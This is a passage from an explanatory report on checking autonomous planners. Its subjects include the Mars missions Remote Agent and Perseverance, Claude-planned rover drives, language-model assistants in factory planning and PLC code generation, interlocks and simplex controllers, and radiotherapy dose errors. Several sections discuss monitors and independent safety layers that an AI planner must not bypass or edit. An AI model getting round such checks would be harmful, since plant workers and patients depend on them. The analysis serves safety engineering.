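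The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests. Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, told the journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. By the rule of three, that many runs without a failure could rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000, and only if the runs resembled the flight. They did not, because the deadlock depended on a coincidence of timing that the testers had not anticipated. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Repeated tests tend to go through the same few, while a model checker tries all of them for the code it covers.

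A plan validator would not have helped either, because nothing was wrong with the plan. The failure did no lasting damage because the designers had included a way to switch Remote Agent off with a single command, from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection. The team also wrote a patch, but mission staff decided not to send it because the deadlock was very unlikely to recur and the patch had not been tested enough.

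### A planner kept simple enough to check

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, spent its first two and a half years following fixed timetables from Earth. Operators could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the motors would be, so they left wide margins. On the older rover Curiosity, activities took on average 28 per cent less time than allotted, according to *In OBP We Trust* by Parjan and Gaines.

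The On Board Planner replaced the timetables on 5 October 2023. People still choose the activities and set their priorities, permitted times and conditions. The software schedules these activities, along with the rover's sleep and heating. A bad schedule could drain the battery too far or run a motor while it is too cold.

The planner builds a schedule as follows:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority.
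2. Look for a time that suits its conditions, the activities already placed, and the rover's energy and heating.
3. If there is one, put the activity there. If not, leave it out.
4. Go on to the next activity, without moving any that are already in place.

Such an algorithm is called greedy. It does no backtracking, meaning it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose the rover is free from 10:00 to 13:00. The first priority is an hour of photography at any time, and the second is a two-hour drive that must start by 10:30. If the planner schedules the photography at 10:00, the drive no longer fits and the planner drops it. A planner that backtracked would move the photography to 12:00 and keep both.

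The On Board Planner is therefore incomplete by design. The rover may miss a drive as a result, but it is not endangered. Operators know the order in which the planner places activities, so they can allow for this limitation.

Once a schedule is running, a second component starts activities earlier if the rover is ready, or later if, say, a motor is still warming up. If an activity slips too far, the component cancels it and the planner makes a new schedule.

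Speed was the main reason for the greedy design. The rover's computer runs at 133 MHz, far slower than a phone, and the planner shares it with other software. Ease of verification also shaped the design, and *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives two examples.

The first concerns running time. The developers derived a formula for the number of operations the scheduler needs. For a fixed number of heating periods, its highest term grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies the work by at most eight. The scheduler had calculated heating times by refining repeated guesses. Partly because of the formula, the developers replaced this procedure with a table, which takes the same time on every look-up and is certain to finish. They could then show that the scheduler always stops, because every part of it has a limit.

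In the other example, the planner adds no new activities within a short window starting at the current time. Scheduling takes time, so an activity due to start now could be late before its schedule is ready. The developers had a way to predict how long scheduling would take and adjust the window to match, which would have made rescheduling more effective. They judged the gain too small to justify the extra code and testing, so they used a fixed window in flight.

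### Turning requirements into tests

Parjan and Gaines describe requirements-based testing. The team wrote 154 requirements for what the software had to do, then designed 32 groups of tests, called verification activities. It kept a table showing which groups gave evidence for which requirement. Reviewers approved the tests beforehand and the results afterwards.

| Where the planner ran | What was real | Main use |
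|---|---|---|
| Light simulator | The scheduling method | Refining the tests |
| Workstation simulator, six times real speed | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Computer testbed | Flight software and two rover computers | Speed and heating |
| Twin rover on Earth | A nearly identical vehicle | Full rehearsals |
| Perseverance, May to July 2023 | Everything | Three cautious first uses |

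One group of tests covered dependencies between activities. An operator can require an earlier activity to have "completed with success" or only to have "finished", which includes failing. In one test, activity C required A to have succeeded and B to have finished. The engineer forced A to fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran D and E, whose looser conditions could be met even if an earlier activity never ran. The rover's driving team arranges its activities this way so that one failure does not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

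An equally loose condition could be fatal in the batch reactor. If add-catalyst required only that cooling had "finished", the software would add the catalyst to a hot tank if cooling failed. The tests show that the software obeys whichever condition the operator chose, but not whether that condition was right.

Another test covered a condition that referred to a missing activity. Activity B could run only if activity X had not been scheduled, and the plan contained no X. The condition is literally true, but the software is required to treat it as false, so a mistyped name prevents an activity from running instead of allowing it to run.

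Tests that cover every requirement can still miss situations the planner could face. The planner revises its schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and again whenever something doesn't go as expected. If a day has 16 revisions and each could go just two ways, the day could unfold in 65,536 ways. To choose which cases to test, the team adapted plans that Perseverance had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days and ran them with the planner in control. Those plans reflect real use but are less informative about rare events.

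The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones concerned heating, where the planner has to work with another complicated system. Some anomalies were fixed in software, and an engineer then repeated the test that had exposed the fault. Others were handled with a workaround, such as a new rule for operators, which leaves the fault in place and depends on people remembering to avoid it.

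The twin rover ran rehearsals in July and November 2022 and a final one in August 2023. More than 150 staff took a training course before the planner went into regular use.

Test equipment is not always available when a mission needs it. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma et al., 2026) reports that engineers had taken motors out of the twin rover for endurance tests just when new driving software was due for testing. The mission installed the software in August 2025 anyway but, where possible, kept the new features switched off until the tests were complete.

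### What the flight record supports

Chien gave detailed figures for September 2025 and updated most of them to December in a conference talk with the same title, *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

| On Board Planner in control | By 25 September 2025 | By December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from Earth | 384 | over 400 |
| Martian days | 656 | over 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 10,688 | about 16 a day |
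| Activities carried out | 11,864 | over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 17.4 km | over 20 km |

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly with the planner in use. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that scientific productivity has risen by more than 10 per cent.

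Chien reports very few anomalies in flight up to September 2025, none of which forced the mission back to fixed timetables. The mission did return to them while Mars was passing behind the Sun, but not because of a fault.

No failure in 10,688 cycles was serious enough to force a return to timetables. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such failure in 3,600 cycles, or one in roughly 220 Martian days. This bound is only a rough guide, because the cycles were not independent trials under constant conditions. All the cycles in a plan share the same instructions and often similar weather. Counting plans instead of cycles gives a bound of one failure in 128 plans.

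The Perseverance rover's driving software shows how strongly failures can cluster. It measures the rover's movement by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. By December 2025 this had worked 99.83 per cent of the time over 42 kilometres. Maimone and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the failures happened on one 75-metre stretch, less than 0.2 per cent of the distance, where the ground was too bland to track. The average failure rate on earlier ground would have been a poor forecast of the rate there.

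The planner has also changed over the course of its flight record. A second release added optional activities, which run only if there is energy to spare, so the early cycles are evidence about somewhat different software. The operators and the rover's fault protection were also active throughout, so the record cannot show how the planner would perform without these safeguards.

Few of the cycles involved an irreversible step. By September 2025 the rover had collected eight rock cores under the planner's control. Even if none of those eight plans had failed, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. People also chose the rocks, so the planner mostly handled timing.

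In spring 2025, with eight tubes left, the sampling team developed a procedure for tipping a core out of a tube. The scientists can now put off sealing a tube, which is irreversible, in case the rover comes across a better rock.

### Two drives with waypoints from a language model

The On Board Planner decides when the rover drives, but human rover planners choose the route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

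Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* explains that engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, first gave Claude material from their years of driving. Claude then worked from orbital images and slope data. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings the rover would send home. That number reflects the detail of the check, which covered only two drives. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards. A simulation can detect that a wheel is heading for a mapped boulder, but it can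 detect soft sand only if the simulated ground is soft in the right place.

The drivers also changed the plans. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level photographs showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Claude had not seen those photographs, although JPL said in its announcement that Claude used the same imagery as human planners. Anthropic calls the changes minor, and the drivers did keep most of the route. But sand permanently trapped the rover Spirit, so even a small correction near sand ripples may be important.

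The rover's drivers, not Claude, planned the start of the second drive from pictures of the ground ahead, as NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows. The same map marks "keep-in zones", areas that the rover's self-driving software may not leave when it picks a path.

That software, AutoNav, did the detailed steering. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how it takes pictures as the rover rolls, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course from one waypoint to the next. In JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, black lines in front of the rover show the paths it was evaluating. AutoNav has assessed the ground for more than 90 per cent of the distance Perseverance has driven. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover was free to steer round obstacles for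 about 75 per cent of the distance.

A poor waypoint would not usually have sent the rover straight into a rock, but sand is harder to recognise. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, human planners expected one hillside to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like terrain that rovers had crossed before. The wheels had little grip, and the rover ended many drives early because it detected too much slip. After trying other ways of driving, including backwards and across the slope, the team got it to firmer ground and up the hill. The slip check served as a runtime monitor that kept a bad route from becoming an irreversible mistake.

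Engineers know roughly how late such a check can come before a mistake becomes irreversible. On the bland stretch, where the rover kept losing track of its movement, they switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground there was also firm.

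Two successful drives say little about how often Claude's routes would fail, because two trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent. The real rate is surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes from the simulation and the engineers' review. The drives also tested Claude's waypoints after correction, with AutoNav and the slip check in place, so they cannot show what would have happened without those protections.

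More informative evidence would be easy to collect. By October 2026 Perseverance had driven more than 45 kilometres, and its operators know where it slipped. They could ask Claude to plan hundreds of those drives, then compare its routes with the ones humans planned and with the conditions the rover encountered. The On Board Planner's testers used old plans in a similar way.

JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time spent planning routes. That would help the team because 25 people, just over half its members, had left by December 2025, and the mission had replaced only 40 per cent of them. But the review that caught the sand ripples also needs experienced drivers, and a smaller team could come to rely on Claude before anyone has measured how often it is wrong.

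### The case for more proof

*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys how NASA missions have checked their autonomous software. All of them relied mainly on testing and human review. The formal methods they used were usually static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. Remote Agent's model checking was one of the few exceptions.

Chien thinks this will not be enough as the software grows more complex, because the number of test cases grows rapidly and reviewers cannot keep up. Testing also misses some defects. He cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's highly verified software, 0.2 for leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. The On Board Planner has about 56,000 lines. After testing, it would still contain five or six defects at the shuttle's rate and about 78 at the survey's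 rate, and nobody knows how many of those could harm the rover.

He gives four reasons why missions have not used more proof. First, someone has to write a formal description of the software and of the property to prove, and either may be wrong. Second, space problems mix geometry, energy and several time scales, which formal languages handle badly. Third, a full search of the possibilities often takes too long, and a partial search can find faults but cannot rule them out. Fourth, the work needs experts, who are rare. Remote Agent illustrates the first reason, since building the model took far longer than checking it, which took about a week.

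His survey also found that most anomalies on the satellite Earth Observing One, which ran under an onboard planner from 2004 to 2017, were systems-engineering problems, not plain coding errors. A proof that the code matches its specification would have missed any that came from a wrong specification. The satellite's designers instead protected it by enforcing the same safety rules in several layers, from the operators' procedures down to the hardware.

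Chien still concludes that formal methods are essential, and the case for them has become stronger since he wrote. Wang and Abdulaziz found that language models can now write most of a machine-checked proof, so the need for expertise is less of an obstacle.

The most promising targets for formal verification are small pieces of code that everything else depends on, such as the few lines that put a task to sleep in Remote Agent. The On Board Planner's scheduler is another, because its greedy method suits a proof by induction. If the rover stays within its energy and temperature limits when nothing is scheduled, and each step adds an activity only where all the limits still hold, then no finished schedule can break one, whatever the operators request. The component that moves activities earlier or later would need its own proof. Both proofs would assume that the planner's tables for calculating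 motor warm-up times are correct, so engineers would still have to check those tables against temperatures measured on Mars.

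## Industrial automation: laboratory trials and independent safety layers

Engineers can walk over to a stopped machine in a factory, but not on Mars. However, a production line may switch products every week, and each switch can require a new plan.

### Planning from a description of the machines

Writing a new planning model for every change requires a specialist. Capability-based planning avoids much of this work by reusing descriptions of the machines. A capability is a machine function whose inputs, outputs and limits are described in a form software can read. For example, a drilling module might be able to drill holes 5 to 10 mm deep. Engineers store these descriptions in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

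Köcher, Vieira da Silva and Fay (2023), in *Automated Process Planning Based on a Semantic Capability Model and SMT*, described a way to generate the planning problem from such descriptions automatically. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, adds numbers to the logical formulas that SAT-based planners use. For a part that needs an 8 mm hole, the constraints might include these:

- If drilling runs at step 2, the part is at the drilling module after step 1.
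- If drilling runs at step 2, the depth is between 5 and 10 mm.
- At the end, the part has a hole 8 mm deep.

A solver then looks for a sequence of functions and numerical values, such as "transport the part, then drill to 8 mm", that satisfies every constraint. If there is no solution, it returns a set of conflicting constraints. Experts can use this set to find the problem, but most operators would struggle to read it.

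### The Hamburg trial

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes how researchers at a university in Hamburg added two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to this planner. The models interpret requests, explain results and propose changes to the knowledge graph, but the solver still makes every plan. A user must confirm the goal before planning starts and approve any change to the graph.

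The trial used a model of a modular production system in the university's laboratory. The trial had 23 test cases, including 13 planning cases that the researchers ran five times each.

| Type of case | Cases | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the machines | 10 | 9 |
| Request with a valid plan | 4 | 4 |
| Request with no valid plan, needing an explanation and a concrete repair | 4 | 3 |
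| Request that becomes solvable after changes to the graph | 5 | 5 |

In one of the last five cases, a user reported, "The conveyor is defective." The system removed the conveyor from the graph, and the solver found a plan that used other machines.

The unsuccessful repair involved a request to move a part to station 15, which the conveyor could not reach. A sensible repair would have changed the destination to station 7, at the far end of the conveyor. In two of the five runs, the language model instead proposed station 3, where the part already was. That removed the conflict, but the part no longer had to move, so the planner dropped the transport step and produced a valid plan that did not do what the user wanted.

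The perfect score in the last row of the table could hide the same error. A case counted as successful if the system applied the change and the solver then found a plan, even if the plan did not match the user's intention. The approval step stopped the system from changing the graph without permission. But Vieira da Silva and colleagues have not yet tested it with non-expert users, so nobody knows how often such users would approve a bad repair.

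### Repairs that remove a safety rule

A bad repair could be much more serious in the batch reactor. Suppose the cooling pump has broken and the solver reports that these four constraints conflict:

- The tank's contents are at 80°C.
- No available function can cool them.
- Catalyst may go in only below 60°C.
- The batch must end with the product ready.

Changing any one of them could make the problem solvable. An operator could repair the pump or cancel the batch, but raising the limit to 85°C is quicker because it means editing one number. The solver would then return the plan fill, add-catalyst, drain. A validator would accept it too, and any proof based on the edited model would no longer cover the danger.

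Human approval prevents this only if the person recognises the number as a safety limit. When a user asked for a 2 mm hole, the Hamburg system proposed "change the hole depth to 5 mm". A proposal to "raise the maximum temperature to 85°C" would look much like that one.

A safer design would store safety limits where the language model cannot edit them and check every finished plan against that separate copy. It would also have to protect measurements, since recording the hot tank as cool would lead to the same dangerous plan.

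### A robot with traceable limits

A record of where each fact came from would make such edits easier to spot. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, proposed a robot architecture with this feature in November 2026. Their example is a robot that fastens a screw in an aluminium part:

1. A vision-language model identifies the objects in camera images. The system records each fact with its source and a confidence score, and takes facts about the hole from design files.
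2. A symbolic planner divides the job into picking up, aligning, inserting and tightening the screw, then verifying the torque. It looks up the torque limit, 0.6 newton metres, in a table of thread sizes and materials.
3. The controller tightens the screw and aborts if the torque rises too quickly, which can mean that the screw has gone in crooked.
4. The system learns from the results. After repeated crooked screws, it might propose lowering the limit to 0.55, subject to an expert's review.

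An auditor could trace the torque limit to the table and the design file, which would be much harder with a single neural network that turned images directly into movements. However, the confidence score for the screw's thread size is only 0.70, and the planner treats the screw and hole as compatible. The architecture lets a planner reject uncertain facts, but the example sets no threshold for doing so. Wickramarachchi and colleagues report no experiments, so the proposal is not yet evidence that such a robot would be safe.

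### Controller code written by language models

A correct plan can still fail if the code that carries it out is wrong. Many factory machines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs. In a common PLC language, one line could control the reactor's catalyst valve:

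```
CatalystValve := PlanRequest AND TankFull AND (Temperature < 60.0);
```

A model checker can try to prove that the program never opens the valve at 60°C or above. Some checkers cover only a fixed number of scans, while a plant may run for millions. K-induction can cover every scan. It proves that the rule holds for the first k scans, and that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it holds for the next one. For the line above, k can be 1, because the output depends only on current inputs. Tools for verifying PLC code are still developing, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) proposes a successor to the established tool PLCverif.

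*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used PLCverif to judge code written by AI agents. The paper's system reviews each program against the requirement, compiles it and runs it with test inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so the system has to repeat these steps before it can deliver the program. Across seven language models, an average of 72.6 per cent of programs passed PLCverif's formal check on 117 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, with 82.1 per cent.

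A program passed if the checker proved at least 80 per cent of its properties. A program with five properties could therefore pass while breaking the one that kept catalyst out of a hot tank. Properties also counted as failures when the checker reached no verdict, so some rejected programs may have been correct. In a separate analysis, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with a standard timer. A reactor program might need such a timer to cool the contents for 30 minutes.

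The specifications had faults too. Tu and colleagues revised 53 of the 117 tasks to fix problems such as wrong constants, contradictions, and properties whose proof showed nothing about the code because they were true of any program.

Checks are also weak when the same system writes both the code and the properties it is checked against. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports a program that passed its own property checks but could not hand over a workpiece in a simulated plant. Both the code and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but in the plant the receiver could confirm only after the gripper had let go. This fault only stopped work, but if the code and the properties shared a misreading of a temperature sensor, the program could let catalyst into a hot tank.

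In the same simulator, GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of easy cases but 25 per cent of hard ones, in which separate jobs shared equipment. It broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of the hard motion-control cases that ran. Four methods that added checks and repairs brought no consistent improvement. Stronger models have appeared since, and nobody has compared the simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

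Some errors are too brief for occasional checks to catch. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. Checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of 157 faulty programs, and checking only the last scan missed 98. An error lasting one scan might do harm if it opens a catalyst valve, though it does little if it only affects a warning lamp.

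### Interlocks and safety integrity levels

Process engineers dealt with unreliable controllers long before language models existed. They assume that the main controller will sometimes be wrong, so they assure a small protective layer. An interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents an action unless a condition holds. The line of PLC code above can serve as an interlock if it runs on a separate controller with its own thermometer and valve. The interlock is then the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

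Even a one-line interlock can contain a mistake. If the thermometer's wire breaks and the controller reads 0°C, the code allows catalyst into the tank whatever the tank's actual temperature. A proof that the valve opens only for readings below 60°C would still succeed. The interlock also has to reject implausible readings.

The international standard IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

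| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more than once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

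Suppose the planner orders catalyst into a hot tank once in 1,000 batches, and the plant runs ten batches a day. The interlock must then act three or four times a year, so the hourly scale applies. At the weak end of SIL 2, it fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years. If every such failure causes an accident, the plant has one accident in about 417,000 batches, which misses the target of fewer than one in a million. An interlock at the weak end of SIL 3 meets the target, with one accident in about 4.2 million batches.

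With a better planner, the interlock doesn't have to be as reliable. If a validator cuts wrong orders to one in 100,000 batches, the interlock has to act only about once in 27 years. The low-demand scale then applies, and even an interlock at the weak end of SIL 1, which fails one time in ten, gives one accident in a million batches. But this calculation leaves out faults that affect both the validator and the interlock, such as a temperature limit that everyone has misunderstood.

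The SIL figures describe random hardware failures. IEC 61508 addresses design mistakes, including software faults, by prescribing stricter development methods at higher levels. A SIL 3 label therefore does not mean that anyone has measured how often the software fails.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

An interlock works well when it is safe to do nothing, as in the reactor before the catalyst goes in. Once the reaction has started, switching everything off would stop the cooling, and the temperature could rise uncontrollably. The protective layer then has to keep the stirrer and cooling running, and perhaps quench the mixture with water. Similarly, a robot's gripper may drop its load on someone if its power is cut.

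The simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles such cases with a simpler, trusted backup controller. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A switch monitors the machine's state and transfers control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

Suppose that, after the catalyst goes in, the planner adjusts the cooling water to save energy. The trusted controller's only action is to open the water valve fully. Tests show that full cooling can stop the temperature rising if the mixture is at or below 80°C when full cooling starts. The switch checks the temperature every ten seconds, and the mixture can warm by up to 3°C in that time, so the switch has to hand over to the trusted controller at 77°C. If an engineer set the threshold to 79°C, a reading of 78.9°C would not trigger the handover, and the mixture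 could reach 81.9°C before the next check.

Shields for learned policies rely on similar reasoning about which states allow recovery, but simplex replaces the controller rather than single actions. The trusted controller also needs working equipment. At T2, the cooling system had failed, so a controller that called for full cooling through the same pipe would not have helped.

Takeovers can be disruptive, which is a reason to have more than one layer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers in nuclear power stations. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system acts if the limitation system fails to keep it there. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system. They also note that a complete shutdown can need expert operators, and cite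 Fukushima. The reactors there shut down automatically after the 2011 earthquake, but their fuel still produced heat, and the tsunami disabled the cooling.

### How standards and EU law treat AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. An AI planner controlling a reactor that is protected by a conventional interlock is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

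A technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. The planned scope of Part 2, which gives guidance, also includes conventional protection for systems that use AI. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026.

The European Union changed its law in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now be in the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission is to write those requirements. A Northern Ireland Assembly document notes that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

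EUROGIP describes the Machinery Regulation as the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. If a conventional interlock performs that function instead, the planner may fall outside this description. That would give manufacturers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the planner and the interlock separate.

### An assurance case for the reactor

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends Assurance 2.0, a method for writing assurance cases in which the smaller claims must together imply the main one. The writers of the case also record doubts, known as defeaters, and must either refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. This guards against collecting only evidence that supports the desired answer.

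For the reactor's target of adding catalyst to a hot tank in fewer than one batch in a million, a short case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture stays under control if catalyst goes in below 60°C | Laboratory tests of the mixture | A second reaction may start at a higher temperature, as at T2 | Test up to the highest temperature the tank could reach if cooling failed |
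| Catalyst can enter only through the interlocked valve | Pipe drawings and an inspection | An operator could pour it in through a hatch | Lock the hatch while the tank is in use |
| The interlock's code opens the valve only for plausible readings below 60°C | A machine-checked proof | Someone may edit the code later | Repeat the proof after every edit |
| The thermometer shows the temperature of the hottest part | Measurements at several depths | Hot spots may form if the stirrer stops | Require the stirrer to be running, and prove the new code |
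| The hardware meets SIL 3 | Component failure data and regular tests | A shut valve may leak | Fit two valves in series and test both for leaks |

If all five claims hold, catalyst can enter a hot tank only after a rare hardware failure. None of the claims concerns the quality of the planner, so the plant could replace a search planner with a language model without rewriting the case, as long as the new planner could not bypass or alter the interlock. But the case covers only this hazard. The plant would need a separate case, perhaps based on a simplex arrangement, for the hazard of a planner turning off the cooling after the catalyst goes in.

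The claim about the mixture deserves the closest review. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements or in the analysis behind them. The number 60 is such a requirement for the reactor, and the proof of the interlock's code assumes it is correct.

They also separate what a test measured from the useful claim people draw from it. A laboratory might observe no runaway in 20 small samples mixed below 60°C, but it does not directly follow that a full tank will behave the same way. A small flask loses heat much faster for its volume than a large tank, so a reaction that stays cool in the flask may run away in the plant. The chemists need either equipment that prevents heat loss or a calculation that corrects for it.

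Assessors also have to say how sure they are. If they give each of the five claims a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 per cent, however the doubts are related. They can then be 95 per cent confident in the main claim. To be 99 per cent confident by the same method, they would have to reduce the average doubt per claim to 0.2 per cent.

Once the plant is running, engineers can watch for signs that the case no longer holds, using measurements that Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators. One useful indicator is how often the interlock blocks the planner. With ten batches a day and one wrong order in 1,000 batches, a block should happen about once every 100 days. Three blocks in a week would suggest that the planner, the feed or a sensor had changed, and engineers should find the cause before they run another batch.

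## Medical treatment planning: accident reports and trials with clinicians

An interlock works in a factory because one number, such as 60°C, can separate safe from unsafe. In radiotherapy, doctors cannot set the prescribed dose far below the danger point, because a dose too weak to harm healthy tissue would cure very few tumours. They therefore accept complications in about 5 per cent of patients, according to the IAEA. For the rectum, 55 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) causes ulcers or narrowing in 1 to 5 per cent of patients within five years, and 80 gray does so in 25 to 50 per cent. Because the margin is so small, hospitals depend heavily on checking the dose before treatment starts.

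### How the dose doubled in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama treated tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt source. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. A physicist traced the outline of each block on an electronic tablet, and treatment planning software calculated how long the beam should run. The institute had bought this conventional software in 1993, so the accident is evidence about how hospitals check computed plans, not about AI.

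In simplified form, the calculation is

treatment time = prescribed dose ÷ dose rate at the tumour

The software accepted at most four blocks per beam, but an oncologist wanted dose maps for treatments with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that the software would accept all the blocks as a single shape if they traced one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges.

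| How the physicist traced the blocks | Calculated treatment time |
|---|---|
| Each block separately | correct |
| All together, with the two loops in opposite directions | essentially correct |
| All together, with both loops in the same direction | about twice what it should be |

The IAEA's investigators reproduced the fault. When they traced both loops in the same direction, the software calculated half the true dose at a depth of 10 cm. It therefore doubled the treatment time, and the patient received twice the prescribed dose. The same error occurred when they traced a single small block in the corner of the beam with a double loop. The software gave no warning, and it drew the blocks in the right places whichever way the physicist had traced them.

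The error affected 28 patients. Eight had died by the time the investigators arrived in May 2001, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The investigators expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

### The missing check

A second physicist checked and signed every patient's chart, but only to confirm that the first had copied the figures correctly. Both assumed that the calculated time was right. In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists again did not check the calculated times, so they found nothing wrong. They did not identify the cause until March 2001.

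Outside auditors missed the error too. In February 2001, while the hospital was using the new method, they planned a treatment with one shielding block, delivered it to a tank of water and measured the dose. In their tests the dose was within 2.1 per cent of the prescription. But nobody had told them about the new way of tracing blocks, so they did not test it.

A manual calculation of each patient's treatment time would have caught the error. When auditors did such calculations for randomly chosen patients in 1999, their results were within 1 per cent of the software's, so a doubled treatment time would have stood out. Measuring the dose in a water tank would also have caught the error, if the physicists had used the new method to plan the test. Staff could even have noticed the problem by comparing patients, because most people with similar treatments needed about 0.6 minutes per beam from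 the front or back, and the affected patients were getting roughly twice that.

Unlike adding catalyst to a reactor, a full course of radiotherapy is spread over 20 to 25 sessions. Each session is irreversible, but the harm from a wrong plan builds up gradually. One patient in Panama had six sessions before moving to another hospital. His total overdose was about 20 per cent, and the investigators expected no catastrophic complications. A check during the first session, such as a radiation detector on the patient's skin, comes too late for that session but can prevent most of the damage.

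### What checks on automated plans catch

Software can outline the organs on a scan and design the whole treatment. Clinics have three main ways to check the result. A second, independent program can recalculate the dose, physicists can deliver the plan to a test object and measure the dose, and a physicist can review the plan.

Software increasingly helps with the review. *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* describes a clinic where a program checks each plan before senior physicists do, and a neural network warns them about unusual settings. An unusual plan may still follow the guidelines, so the warning only shows them where to look. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026) explain in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* that such tools verify many settings in seconds and leave physicists more time for difficult questions.

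Recalculating or measuring the dose would expose a fault like Panama's. Neither check reveals that someone asked for the wrong treatment, because a plan can deliver exactly the planned dose to the wrong region. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicists would notice such errors.

Court and colleagues used a prototype that plans prostate treatments automatically after the user enters the dose, the targets and the margin. The margin is a border added around each target because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position twice. The standard margin around the prostate was 6 mm, or 4 mm at the back. They made 20 plans and put errors into five of them. Three had a margin of only 3 mm, one had a prescription of 66 gray instead of 60, and one had both errors. Five physicists then reviewed all 20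 plans without knowing what the study was about.

The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and flagged none of the correct ones. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80 per cent, but it may be nearer 70, because their list of cases has one wrong prescription in each half of the study, and four physicists caught the first and three caught the second.

The results for margins were much worse. The counts in the last column follow from the error rates in the paper.

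| Physicist | Wrong margins found, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

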